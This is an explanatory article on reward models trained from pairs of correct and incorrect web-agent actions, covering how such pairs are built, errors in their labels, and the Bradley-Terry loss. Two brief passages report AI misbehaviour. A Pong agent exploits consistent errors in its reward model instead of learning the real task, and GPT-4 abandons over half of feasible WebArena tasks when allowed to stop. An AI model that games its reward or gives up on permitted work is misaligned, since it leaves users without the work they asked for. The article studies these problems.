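# Reward models trained on pairs of agent actions, and how their scores relate to task success

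## Agents, actions and reward models

In current AI research, an agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser or a code repository. A reward model is a separate model that scores what the agent has done or might do next. Researchers often train a reward model on pairs of actions that the agent could take at the same point in a task, one correct and one incorrect, so that it learns to score the correct action higher. They hope that an agent guided by these scores will finish more tasks. Whether it does depends on how closely the reward model's accuracy on single steps relates to success on whole tasks.

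### One task on a website

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four kinds of website, including an online shop and a discussion forum, and 812 tasks for agents to carry out on them. One task is to post on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York City.

At the first step the agent receives this instruction and the forum's front page, often as a numbered text list of the page's links, buttons and boxes. It replies with one action from a small set (click, type, scroll, go back, open an address and a few more). For example, it issues `click [1582]` to press the button numbered 1582. The browser carries out the action and returns the resulting page. One way to complete the task is to open the list of forums, choose the one for New York City, open the form for a new post, type the question, press the submit button and stop.

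The policy is the model that proposes these actions. The state is the information it has at a given step (the instruction, its earlier actions and the page now in view), though in formal treatments "state" means the full condition of the site, including server data the agent never sees. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions, from the front page to the decision to stop. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, collected human demonstrations of web tasks and found a median of about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones, with some running past 40.

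Once the agent stops, a short program checks whether it succeeded. For the New York question, the program finds the newest post and checks that its address belongs to the New York forum and that its text contains the right phrase. For a task that requires an answer, such as the date of the user's last shampoo purchase, it compares the agent's answer with a reference. Task success means that the final state or answer meets the task's requirements, whatever steps the agent took. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) applies the same rule.

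### What the final result leaves out

Suppose the agent chooses the wrong forum at the second step and carries out the rest correctly. The program reports a failure without identifying the second step as the cause, so the correct actions receive the same verdict as the wrong one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes it for mathematics. A reward model trained only on final results has to infer where an incorrect solution went wrong. On hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere, another "incorrect" label adds very little information. Kim and colleagues raise the same objection to success-or-failure rewards for long web tasks.

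Every failure scores zero, so the score also doesn't show how close an attempt came to success. Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students try a sample of their tasks, and the students completed 78% of them. About half of the failures were misreadings or omissions, such as giving the travel distance instead of the travel time, or a name without the required email address. In the other half, the students' actions were far from what the task required.

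Successes can also be misleading because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still pass. A similar problem arises in WebArena, where some tasks are impossible and the right response is to say so. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task looked impossible, it also gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Some of its successes on the impossible tasks were therefore probably due more to a tendency to give up than to an understanding of the site.

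Agents cannot undo some of their actions. A model solving a mathematics problem can write many solutions and choose one at the end, but an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight, in Kim and colleagues' example, may be left with tickets that it cannot return. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) gives the example of placing an order in an online shop. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that separates safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones, such as submitting a form or deleting an item. It scores the candidate actions before executing any of them and puts off the destructive ones. After a destructive action, it no longer treats any earlier page as one it can return to.

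A model that scores only finished attempts can still help an agent when the task can be safely repeated or undone. Because looking up an old shampoo order changes nothing, an agent could do it eight times and keep the best answer. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* notes that in programming, the agent can usually undo or reset its work. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such a model cannot guide a web agent during a task at all. The argument from plane tickets does hold for tasks that change something on somebody else's server, which are a large share of what people would want a web agent for.

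### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a state and an action, or a whole trajectory, and returns a score. It doesn't need a reference answer when it is used, so it can score tasks that have no checking program, which includes most tasks outside benchmarks.

One use of these reward models is best-of-n selection, which does not change the policy. The policy proposes several actions for the same state, the reward model ranks them, and the agent executes the top-ranked one. Kim and colleagues sample five candidates at each step.

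The other use is in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial. It receives a number, the reward, after each action or at the end, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. The total is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Because the total includes later rewards, an early action can earn credit for what it makes possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) accordingly treats the subject as one of sequential decisions with delayed consequences. In a video game, the environment can supply the reward because the game keeps a score, but a website has no score, so the reward model supplies the reward instead.

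A wrong score has different effects in selection and in training. *PRO-CUA* (2026) observes that during selection, a single mistaken preference can decide which action the agent executes. If that action submits a form, the mistake can't be undone. Training pools rewards from many states and many sampled actions, which *PRO-CUA* argues makes it more tolerant of noise. This argument holds for scattered errors, but not for errors that always point the same way, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw this in Pong when they trained an agent against a reward model that had learned only from judgements gathered at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up extremely long volleys.

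Reward models also differ in what they score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a single score to a complete response, and a process reward model as one that scores each step given the steps before it. Step scores can be combined into a score for the whole attempt. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data, describes taking the sum or the mean. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, because they read each one as the probability that the step is correct. If an attempt has four steps scored 0.95 and one, the choice of the wrong forum, scored 0.10, the mean is still 0.78, but the product is 0.08.

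Papers use the word "process" for more than one kind of reward model. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), on agents that repair software, uses it for a model that scores the whole attempt after it ends, against a weighted list of criteria. Such a model can still give two failed attempts different scores if one came closer to the faulty code.

Liu and colleagues distinguish between a step that is correct in itself and one that raises the chance of a correct final result. For example, opening the list of forums doesn't post anything, but the route above depends on it. Kim and colleagues found that their model undervalued some steps like this, such as a scroll that would have brought the needed information into view one step later. *AgentPRM* (2025) tries to measure both the immediate progress of an action and its longer-term promise. The scoring model in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026)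 separately judges whether the agent carried out an action properly and whether the action helped with the current subgoal.

### Why researchers train on comparisons

A preference pair records a judgement about which of two candidate actions is better in a given state, with the better labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". This judgement can be easier to make than scoring a single action. For example, opening the list of forums is a good first action, but two people would probably give it different scores out of ten, even though they would agree at once that it is better than logging out.

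Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Their contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. To see whether the form of the data mattered apart from human convenience, they also trained reward models on the true numerical rewards. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

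That evidence comes from people watching robots and video games. It applies only partly to web actions, because many of the pairs in agent research come from demonstrations and automatic rules rather than from a person comparing the two actions. A pair also records only which action is better, not how much better it is or whether either action is good. Liu and colleagues note that the usual training objective constrains only the differences between scores.

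### From paired comparisons to agents

The statistics date from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in which every item has a hidden strength, and the relative strengths of two items determine the odds that one will beat the other. Chess ratings use the same idea. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to human comparisons in this way and used it as the reward. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots performed almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. From about 2022 developers used human preferences between pairs of responses to train chat models.

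Supervision of single steps became prominent through work on mathematics. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released some 800,000 human labels on the steps of worked solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral rather than comparing pairs of steps. Lightman and colleagues then tested reward models on recent exam questions by having them choose among 100 candidate solutions to each. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. Earlier work on primary-school mathematics had found little difference between the two methods, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to that work's smaller amount of step-level data.

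Reward models for agents became a distinct research topic in 2025, although *AgentRM* (2025) lists earlier projects that had trained them for particular tasks. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) presented a general framework for training agents with step-level rewards. Kim and colleagues then introduced a dataset of about 40,000 step-level preference pairs for the web and what they believed to be the first reward model trained specifically to evaluate web navigation.

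Such collections make it easy to test a reward model without running an agent. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses the two common measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the chosen action above the rejected one, and guessing gives 50%. The stricter measure requires the model to rank the chosen action above all four rejected alternatives for the same state, and guessing gives 20%.

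A reward model can score high on these tests while the agent using it has only modest success on tasks. On 69 test steps from WebArena, the larger of Kim and colleagues' models ranked the correct action first among five 95.7% of the time with a reference checklist of subgoals, and 94.2% of the time with a checklist it wrote itself. The same model then chose actions for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, on 165 WebArena tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 23.64% to 34.55%, or from 39 tasks to 57, a real gain that still left about two thirds of the tasks unfinished. Liu and colleagues warn in general terms that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in use, and *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) tests both.

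## How pairs of correct and incorrect actions are made

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) shows a typical preference pair in full. The instruction is to find the 2026 submission page on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The agent has already searched for "ICLR" and opened the conference's homepage. One candidate action is to click "Call for Papers", with the stated reason that it would probably lead to the submission details. The other is to click "About", with the stated reason that this section might contain an overview with a link to them. The label marks "Call for Papers" as the better action.

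A reward model receives all of this, along with the text of the page, as one training record. (The page text in the example lists a "Calls" button but neither of the two links, so it is probably abridged.) Few people would dispute the label, but it is less clear in what sense "About" is incorrect, since the agent could open that page, find nothing useful and go back. Researchers use at least four standards of correctness, which sometimes lead to different labels for the same action.

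### Four standards of correctness

The strictest standard is agreement with a reference answer. It suits tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program that name a function and give a value for each of its parameters. If the reference call sets `player_count` to 6, a call that sets it to 5 is wrong.

This standard can be too strict on a screen. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) re-examined AndroidControl, a benchmark of recorded tasks on Android phones. The usual grading compared the position of the agent's tap with that of the recorded tap and allowed little or no tolerance, so a tap on the other end of the same button could count as a mistake. When Leung and colleagues accepted a tap anywhere on the right element, the measured success of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model, rose from 61.2% to 71.7% on the harder tasks without any change to the model.

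Many web datasets treat whatever a human expert did as correct. This is convenient because a recorded demonstration provides a label for every step, but it also labels the expert's habits and detours as correct.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models on desktop computer tasks, defines correctness by the chance of success. If oᵢ is what the agent observes at step i and aᵢ is its action, the action is correct when

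P(success | oᵢ₊₁, aᵢ) > P(success | oᵢ).

An action is correct if it makes the attempt more likely to succeed, incorrect if it makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and redundant if it doesn't change the probability of success. The annotators mostly left out redundant actions, because these actions did little harm and were hard to identify reliably.

Judging an action by how much it changes the probability of success is closest to what a user wants, but it is hard to do. The probability depends on the agent that continues from that point. A capable agent that opens "About" loses a click or two, while a weak one may never find its way back. To measure the probability, a researcher must have an agent continue many times from the same point and count the successes. Researchers do this for mathematics, but *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* points out that nobody can copy or reset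 a live website at will. Restorable copies of websites, such as WebArena's, make the measurement possible, though it still takes many runs. For *CUARewardBench*, people estimated the change in probability instead of measuring it.

The fourth standard is a person's judgement that the action serves the task. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), one annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen. Three others then independently labelled each remaining step as aligned with the task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, and the majority decided. Their agreement over 2,264 actions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. People can therefore apply this standard consistently, though removing the uninformative steps first may have made it easier.

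The same action can be correct by one of these standards and incorrect by another. Suppose the expert clicks a search box and then types "Sony camera", while the agent types into the box without clicking first. The agent's action matches neither the reference nor what the expert did, so it fails both of those tests. But it leaves the chance of success at least as high as the expert's click does, and most people would accept it. A needless scroll by the expert, on the other hand, is correct by the expert standard but redundant by the standard of *CUARewardBench*.

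### Tool calls that differ from a reference

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (2025) built the pairs for *ToolRM* from public datasets that contained user requests, lists of available functions and reference calls. They first replaced function and parameter names with random strings and reordered the fields, so that a model that had seen the dataset in training could not simply reproduce the answer from memory.

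Eleven openly available models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, answered the requests. Agarwal and colleagues discarded every call that exactly matched the reference, treated the rest as incorrect and kept one incorrect call per request. In each pair, the reference is the chosen action and the model's call is the rejected one. Of the resulting 180,000 examples, 85,000 come from single requests, 85,000 from longer conversations and 10,000 from cases in which the model lacks the information it needs to respond.

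This method has the advantage of collecting mistakes that models really make, including some that a researcher would not have thought to invent. But it also counts any departure from the reference as a mistake. If two calls would satisfy a request and the dataset lists only one, the other can end up as a rejected action.

Agarwal and colleagues made their test set, FC-RewardBench, in much the same way. They took requests and reference calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use, and collected wrong calls from 25 models, the largest with 685 billion weights. The test set has 1,500 pairs, each with a different request.

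### Expert actions against model actions

Websites have no reference answer for each step, so Kim and colleagues had people supply one. Their dataset, the WebPRM Collection, covers 50 websites. After a three-hour training session, each annotator wrote 20 tasks for each of three or four sites, carried them out and recorded every action. Project managers checked the recordings and threw out 15% of the data. The human-recorded part of the collection has 851 tasks, and every action in a recording counts as correct.

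For the incorrect actions, Kim and colleagues sampled five candidate actions at each step from several models and kept those that differed from the expert's. One of these models, GPT-4o-mini, was used specifically to produce different actions. Another was a small model trained on the experts' recordings, so its mistakes were presumably closer to what an expert would do.

Kim and colleagues then used a set of rules to choose which of the differing actions to keep as incorrect. If the expert scrolled, any other type of action counted as wrong. If the expert clicked, a click on a different element counted as wrong unless the two elements were equivalent in meaning. If the expert and the model acted on the same element and differed only in whether they clicked or typed first, the model's action did not count as wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot guarantee correct labels.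 The scrolling rule looks especially harsh, because clicking a visible link is not necessarily a mistake when the expert scrolled first.

The final collection has 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones, with at most five rejected actions for each expert action. It is usually described as having 40,000 pairs, which seems to be the sum of these two numbers. Matching each rejected action with its expert action gives 30,960 pairs, a little over three per step.

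The explanations that accompany the actions also differ between the two sides. The experts had not written down their reasons, so Kim and colleagues had a large vision-language model write them afterwards, using a screenshot of the result of each action. The models that produced the rejected actions presumably wrote their explanations without seeing the result. A reward model given these explanations could learn to tell the two kinds apart instead of comparing the actions. *WebArbiter* includes the explanations in its training data, while *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, which warns of such stylistic cues, leaves them out.

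### Shortest paths and four wrong actions

Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on the WebPRM Collection and built a new test set, WebPRMBench. WebPRMBench has 1,150 states, each with one correct action and four incorrect ones.

The correct actions come from agents' attempts that human reviewers had already confirmed as successful. Zhang and colleagues selected the attempts that finished each task in the fewest steps. Annotators then checked that every step made progress and revised any attempt with a detour to recover the shortest valid route. A needless scroll therefore no longer counts as correct, which addresses one objection to copying an expert.

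To get incorrect actions, Zhang and colleagues sampled alternatives from a wide range of models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemini-2.5-Pro. They used rules to remove actions that might still work, and reviewers discarded any others that looked valid. The researchers kept four of the remaining actions for each state.

Defining the correct action by the shortest route makes some workable actions incorrect. In one case study by Zhang and colleagues, the task is to create a milestone on GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent can click "Issues", from which it can create one directly, or "Project information", which they describe as a detour. They count "Issues" as correct. That preference is sensible, but a reward model that learns it is learning something about efficiency, and an agent that took the longer route might still finish the task.

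The correct actions in WebPRMBench may also not all come from shortest routes. Of its 1,150 states, 201 come from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena (office software tasks), 30 from AssistantBench (open-ended questions on real sites) and 707 from Mind2Web, an older collection of human demonstrations on real websites. An earlier test set by Kim and colleagues also has exactly 707 states from Mind2Web, and it treats the original demonstrators' actions as the correct ones. If Zhang and colleagues reused that portion, then about 61% of WebPRMBench treats the demonstrators' actions as correct.

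### Labels inferred from outcomes

All of these methods need somebody to supply correct actions in advance. An agent's own attempts take less work to label, since each ends in success or failure. The simplest approach is to label every action with the outcome of its attempt. This creates a credit assignment problem, because sound actions in a failed attempt are labeled incorrect.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, give the example of an online shopping task in which the agent must search for Coca-Cola, sort the results by price and add the first item to the cart. In two attempts, the agent reaches the same page of results and correctly clicks the sort button. One attempt succeeds, and the other fails because of a later mistake. If every action is given the label of its attempt's outcome, the same click in the same state is labelled correct once and incorrect once. Chen and colleagues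 found such conflicts at a rate of 38.71% in attempts at Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and 26.95% in attempts at C-WebShop, their own set of 50 Chinese shopping tasks.

To solve this, Chen and colleagues merge attempts into a tree. They treat two states as the same if their web addresses match, after some tidying, and either their screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. The two attempts at buying Coca-Cola then share one path as far as the sort button and split where the agent's choices differ. At each split, they can compare actions that the agent took in the same state, as a preference pair requires.

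They score each branch partly by how directly it leads to the goal:

progress = (fewest steps for the whole task) ÷ (steps taken so far + fewest steps still needed).

If a task takes at least six steps, an action that leaves the agent on the shortest route after two steps, with four to go, gets 6 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1. An action that leaves it with six steps to go gets 6 ÷ (2 + 6) = 0.75. Chen and colleagues multiply this number by a weight between 2 and 5. They add one point if a vision-language model judges that the action had its intended effect on the page, add one if its format is valid, and subtract one if the agent has looped. With a weight of 4, the two actions score 6 and 5 if both have their intended effect, are validly formatted and avoid a loop, so the first becomes the chosen action.

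The number of steps still needed comes from the tree, so it depends on the attempts the agent happened to make. If the agent opened a promising page only once and then made mistakes, the tree has no successful route from that page, so a good action can lose the comparison. More attempts from the same state would reduce this error but also some of the cost savings.

Chen and colleagues used their labels to train agents directly, without a separate reward model. The clearest evidence on label quality comes from their tests of KTO, which trains on single actions marked as desirable or undesirable. On Online-Mind2Web, KTO with the conflicting labels raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3-14B only from 26.8% to 27.1%. With step labels from the tree, the rate was 34.4%. On C-WebShop, with a different model, the tree labels raised the success rate from 72.9% to 77.6%, a difference of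 only two or three tasks out of 50. The full method, which trains on pairs and gives more weight to those with a large difference in score, reached 38.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 78.6% on C-WebShop.

In *CUARewardBench*, annotators judged actions separately from outcomes. They looked for bad actions in successful attempts and good actions in failed ones, and labelled 182 good and 164 bad actions in all.

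### Valid actions labelled incorrect

The most serious defect in these datasets is that some rejected actions would have worked. Kim and colleagues cite the search box as an example. Leung and colleagues found the reverse case in AndroidControl, in a task to look for a venison goulash recipe. The reference action was to type the text, and the grading rejected a click on the search bar.

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* gives the best available estimate of how often the rejected action in a pair is valid. In a manual check of 100 randomly chosen pairs from the *WebArbiter* training data, 30 of the rejected actions were valid alternatives, compared with 12 out of 100 in the paper's own dataset, SurfPRM-Data. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 22% to 40% for *WebArbiter* and 7% to 20% for SurfPRM-Data. The people who did the check also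 made the competing dataset. Still, even at the low end of the range for *WebArbiter*, more than one training pair in five would teach the reward model to score a valid action too low.

Automatic filtering missed most pairs in which the action labeled incorrect was a valid alternative. For SurfPRM-Data, a strong language model judged each of 10,000 pairs five times, and the filter removed a pair only if the model contradicted the label all five times. This removed 179 pairs (1.8%), but people then found valid alternatives in 12% of a sample. The 98.21% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

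The rate also depends on the kind of task. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), which covers agents that locate items on a screen from a description, cites an estimate that at most 6% of clicks on the wrong element are valid alternatives. The figure is probably low because the description usually fits only one element, whereas a web task often allows several next steps. MobiBench, a benchmark for phone agents that the paper also cites, lists several valid actions per step and shows that grading against a single path underestimates task success.

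Leung and colleagues tried to correct errors in AndroidControl. They took the samples that three strong models had all failed, had a language model diagnose each one, and had experts review a large share of its corrections. They attribute 8.12% of samples to several valid actions, 24.13% to unclear instructions and 37.63% to a wrong reference. These percentages probably describe only the failed samples, because they add up to about 70%, while the paper elsewhere puts the flawed part of the benchmark at about 30%. After the corrections, Qwen3-VL-235B's success rate rose again, from 71.7% to 76.5%. Some rise was almost inevitable, because they looked for errors only in samples that all three models had failed, so a faulty reference that one of the models happened to match would have stayed in place.

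In a test set, wrong labels put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a share e of the pairs have their labels the wrong way round. A perfect reward model, which always prefers the better action, will agree with the sound labels and disagree with the reversed ones, so its measured accuracy is 1 − e. With 12% of labels reversed, it scores 88%. For a model that is truly right on a share a of the pairs, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, the measured accuracy is

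a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A model that is right 90% of the time would then score 80.4%.

Wrong labels lower best-of-five accuracy more than pairwise accuracy, because a perfect model fails on a state if even one of the four rejected actions is better than the one labelled correct. If each rejected action independently has a 12% chance of being better, a perfect model succeeds on 0.88⁴, or about 60%, of states.

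These figures assume that the rejected action is actually better. A valid alternative is often just as good as the expert's action, in which case the pair has no right answer. A perfect model that breaks such ties at random agrees with the label on half of these pairs, on average, so the ceiling for pairwise accuracy is 1 − e/2, or 94% in the example. The two manual checks covered training data, so they do not give e for WebPRMBench, whose makers reviewed the rejected actions by hand.

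A reward model can score higher than a perfect judge on pairs made from demonstrations. If the demonstrators nearly always clicked a search box before typing, a model can learn that habit and match labels that a perfect judge would dispute. This raises its accuracy on test pairs made the same way, but also makes it more likely to reject an action that works.

### Easy and hard incorrect actions

Some incorrect actions are easy to reject without understanding the task. For example, a click on an element that is not on the page can be rejected by checking whether the element exists. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* therefore counts the pairs in which both actions are of the same type and use elements that exist. Only 24.19% of the *WebArbiter* training pairs meet these conditions. In most of the others, the incorrect action names a missing element or differs in type from the correct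 one, so a reward model could do well on them with superficial checks.

In the test set of Zhang and colleagues, actions that fill in a box are about twice as likely to be correct as clicks. Of the actions that fill in a box, 234 are correct and 401 incorrect (37% correct), while 808 clicks are correct and 3,735 incorrect (18% correct). This suggests that the type of action gives a modest clue to whether it is correct, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it gives no reliable clue because the correct and incorrect actions have similar mixtures of types.

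FC-RewardBench offers a more detailed picture of what goes wrong. Agarwal and colleagues sorted its 1,500 incorrect calls by type of error:

| Error | Calls |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of functions | 245 |
| Missing optional parameter | 78 |
| Missing required parameter | 45 |
| Wrong parameter type | 43 |
| Unexpected parameter | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

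A wrong value, the most common error, is often hard to spot. In an example call that Agarwal and colleagues print to show their prompt, the user gives a height of 5 feet 10 inches, which is 70 inches, but the call contains 68. The call is well formed and uses the right function, so only someone who does the conversion will notice the error. A missing required parameter is much easier to spot because the catalogue lists the required parameters. The 403 wrong function names could be easy or hard to spot. A name that is not in the catalogue is an obvious error, but recognising that a real function does the wrong job takes some understanding of the request.

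Two versions of a model with only 0.5 billion weights supplied 687 of the 1,500 incorrect calls. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes and probably different ones, so a reward model's accuracy on this set may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on their calls.

Other researchers consider difficulty when choosing pairs. *CUARewardBench* favours bad actions that greatly reduce the chance of success but that an agent is likely to take because they look reasonable. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares whole trajectories and has several language models score each one. It calls a pair hard if the two median scores differ by one point and easy if they differ by two or more. This method measures how difficult a pair is for the judging models, which may differ from how difficult it is for people.

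SurfPRM-Data makes its hard cases deliberately. Its makers combined successful demonstrations into a map of each website, showing which elements lie inside others and which ones people used in succession. Six rules then propose incorrect actions from the map:

- choose a nearby element, such as 25 February instead of 28 January in a booking calendar
- choose an element with similar text in a different part of the site, such as the 1984 film *Dune* instead of the 2021 one
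- repeat an earlier action
- act too early, for instance by submitting a search before typing anything
- move away from the goal
- return to a page already visited

In practice, 92% of the pairs use similar text or moves away from the goal. The share of pairs with two real elements and the same type of action rises to 74.60%.

Making incorrect actions harder to tell from correct ones also makes bad labels more likely, since an action that closely resembles the correct one may well be correct too. To reduce this risk, when the rule for similar text proposes an element, the makers drop it if the map connects it to the correct one within four steps, because it might belong to another workable route. They also tested a version that drew equally hard-looking actions from the current page without using the map. A small reward model reached an average pairwise accuracy of 74.20% when trained on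 the *WebArbiter* pairs, 75.50% on the pairs made without the map, and 80.65% on the pairs made with it.

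## What a score learned from pairs means

Some reward models return a number, and others write out a judgement in words. To build the first kind, researchers usually replace the last layer of a language model. The original layer converts the model's internal representation of a text into a score for every possible next word, and the new layer converts it into a single score for the whole text. Agarwal and colleagues made this change to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Each model receives the list of available functions, the conversation so far and a proposed tool call, and returns one number for the call.

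Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write out the calculation for chat models, which score responses to prompts. With a state s in place of the prompt and an action a in place of the response, it is

r(s, a) = w · h(s, a) + b.

Here h(s, a) is the representation, which is a long list of numbers. The vector w contains a weight for each number, and b is a constant. Training changes w and usually also the language model's weights, which determine h.

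### From two scores to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model converts the two scores of a pair into a probability that the chosen action is the better one. If r⁺ is the score of the chosen action and r⁻ the score of the rejected one, then

P = exp(r⁺) ÷ (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m)).

The difference r⁺ − r⁻ is the margin. The loss for the pair is −log P, with the natural logarithm, and training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of the loss determines how much each weight changes:

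∇loss = −(1 − P) ∇(r⁺ − r⁻).

An update on a pair therefore raises its margin, and 1 − P sets the strength of the push.

In the pair from the conference website, "Call for Papers" is the chosen link and "About" is the rejected one. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.9, so P is 0.711, the loss is 0.341 and the push is 0.289. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.289, the loss 1.241 and the push 0.711, so a misranked pair gets a stronger correction. At a margin of 6, the push is only about 0.002.

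*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which 0.711 would be a real probability. Each candidate has a fixed true value, each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two candidates follows a logistic distribution. The 0.711 would then be the share of annotators who prefer "Call for Papers". Few datasets of agent actions are produced this way, because each pair typically has only one label. Sun and colleagues also argue that picking the best candidate requires only the right ranking, which an ordinary classifier can learn too.

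### A free constant in every state

Because the loss depends only on margins, it doesn't fix the level of the scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this for prompts and responses, and the same proof works for states and actions. Let c(s) be any number that depends on the state but not on the action, and let r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s). Then

r′(s, a⁺) − r′(s, a⁻) = [r(s, a⁺) + c(s)] − [r(s, a⁻) + c(s)]
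= r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻).

Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the margin, the probability or the loss. A reward model that scores the two links 101.2 and 100.3 fits the label as well as one that scores them 1.2 and 0.3.

The constant can differ from state to state. When both actions in a pair always share a state, as they do in the step-level datasets described above, training doesn't fix how scores in one state compare with scores in another. Suppose one agent has typed its question into the right form on the New York forum and only has to press "submit", while another has posted the question in the wrong forum and its best action is to go back. A reward model could score "submit" at 1 and "go back" at 5 and still rank every pair correctly. The 5 means only that going back is better than the other actions on that page, not that the attempt is going well.

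This undermines some natural uses of the score. Stopping an attempt when its score drops below zero relies on a level that training never set, and so does choosing between two attempts by adding up their step scores. Lightman and colleagues could multiply step scores because their scores were probabilities, but scores learned from pairs are not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer wherever a system needs a probability, though a layer whose only input is the score cannot distinguish a good state from a bad one if both have the same score. Best-of-n selection at a single step avoids the problem because all the candidates share a state and therefore the same constant.

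The constants are untrained, but they aren't arbitrary, because one network scores every state. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the ranking of chatbots from public votes, where 130 models had been in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 each on average. That is enough to estimate each chatbot's strength from its own record. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from features it shares with other responses.

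Similar states will therefore tend to get similar constants. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives the example of changing one word in a prompt without changing its meaning, which probably doesn't change the value of each response. The paper also acknowledges that values might change so sharply between prompts that lessons from one don't transfer to another. Two product pages in the same shop are probably similar enough for their scores to be roughly comparable, but there is much less reason to expect this of a checkout page and a discussion forum.

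The constants might track progress by accident. If the explanations attached to chosen actions often include statements that the agent has found what it was looking for, a network could learn to score such statements highly, which would raise the scores of states near the end of a task. But the loss would not correct the network if it had learned the opposite tendency.

Reward models trained on the same pairs can rank new outputs differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on text summaries, varying only the random seeds. The smallest models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, averaging 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet at every size, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new summaries was best. The pairs train the order of summaries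 within a prompt but not the level of their scores, so the level could presumably vary at least as much.

### Reward centring

Eisenstein and colleagues encountered the free constant when they combined the scores of several reward models. Suppose one model scores two actions 5 and 4, and another scores them 0.1 and 0.2. If a cautious developer takes the lower score for each action, the results are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second model alone determines the ranking, merely because its scores are lower overall. Taking the median has the same weakness.

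Their solution, reward centring, adds a penalty to the loss for each pair:

penalty = η (r⁺ + r⁻)².

Agarwal and colleagues use it for their tool-call models with η = 0.01. (Both papers print the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would drive the scores away from zero, but their stated aim is to centre them.)

For the scores 1.2 and 0.3, the sum is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.0225. For 101.2 and 100.3, the penalty is about 406, far more than the loss of 0.341. The penalty is zero when the scores are 0.45 and −0.45, which keep the margin at 0.9. Centring thus chooses the constant for each state that puts the midpoint of the pair's scores at zero.

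Centring sets the midpoint between the chosen and rejected actions' scores to zero, whether the state is hopeless or nearly finished. "Submit" on the right forum and "go back" from the wrong one then each score about half of their margin over the rejected action. A positive score now means that an action scores closer to the chosen action than to the rejected one. But centring also removes any information about the state's chance of success that the scores might have picked up by accident.

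Centred scores also depend on the quality of the rejected actions. Suppose training produces a margin of 6 where the rejected action was absurd and a margin of 1 where it was almost correct. The chosen actions then score 3 and 0.5, so the correct action scores higher in the state with the worse alternative. If a state has several rejected actions, as in the web datasets, the penalty cannot bring every midpoint to zero. Instead, it pulls the midpoint between the chosen action's score and the average rejected score towards zero.

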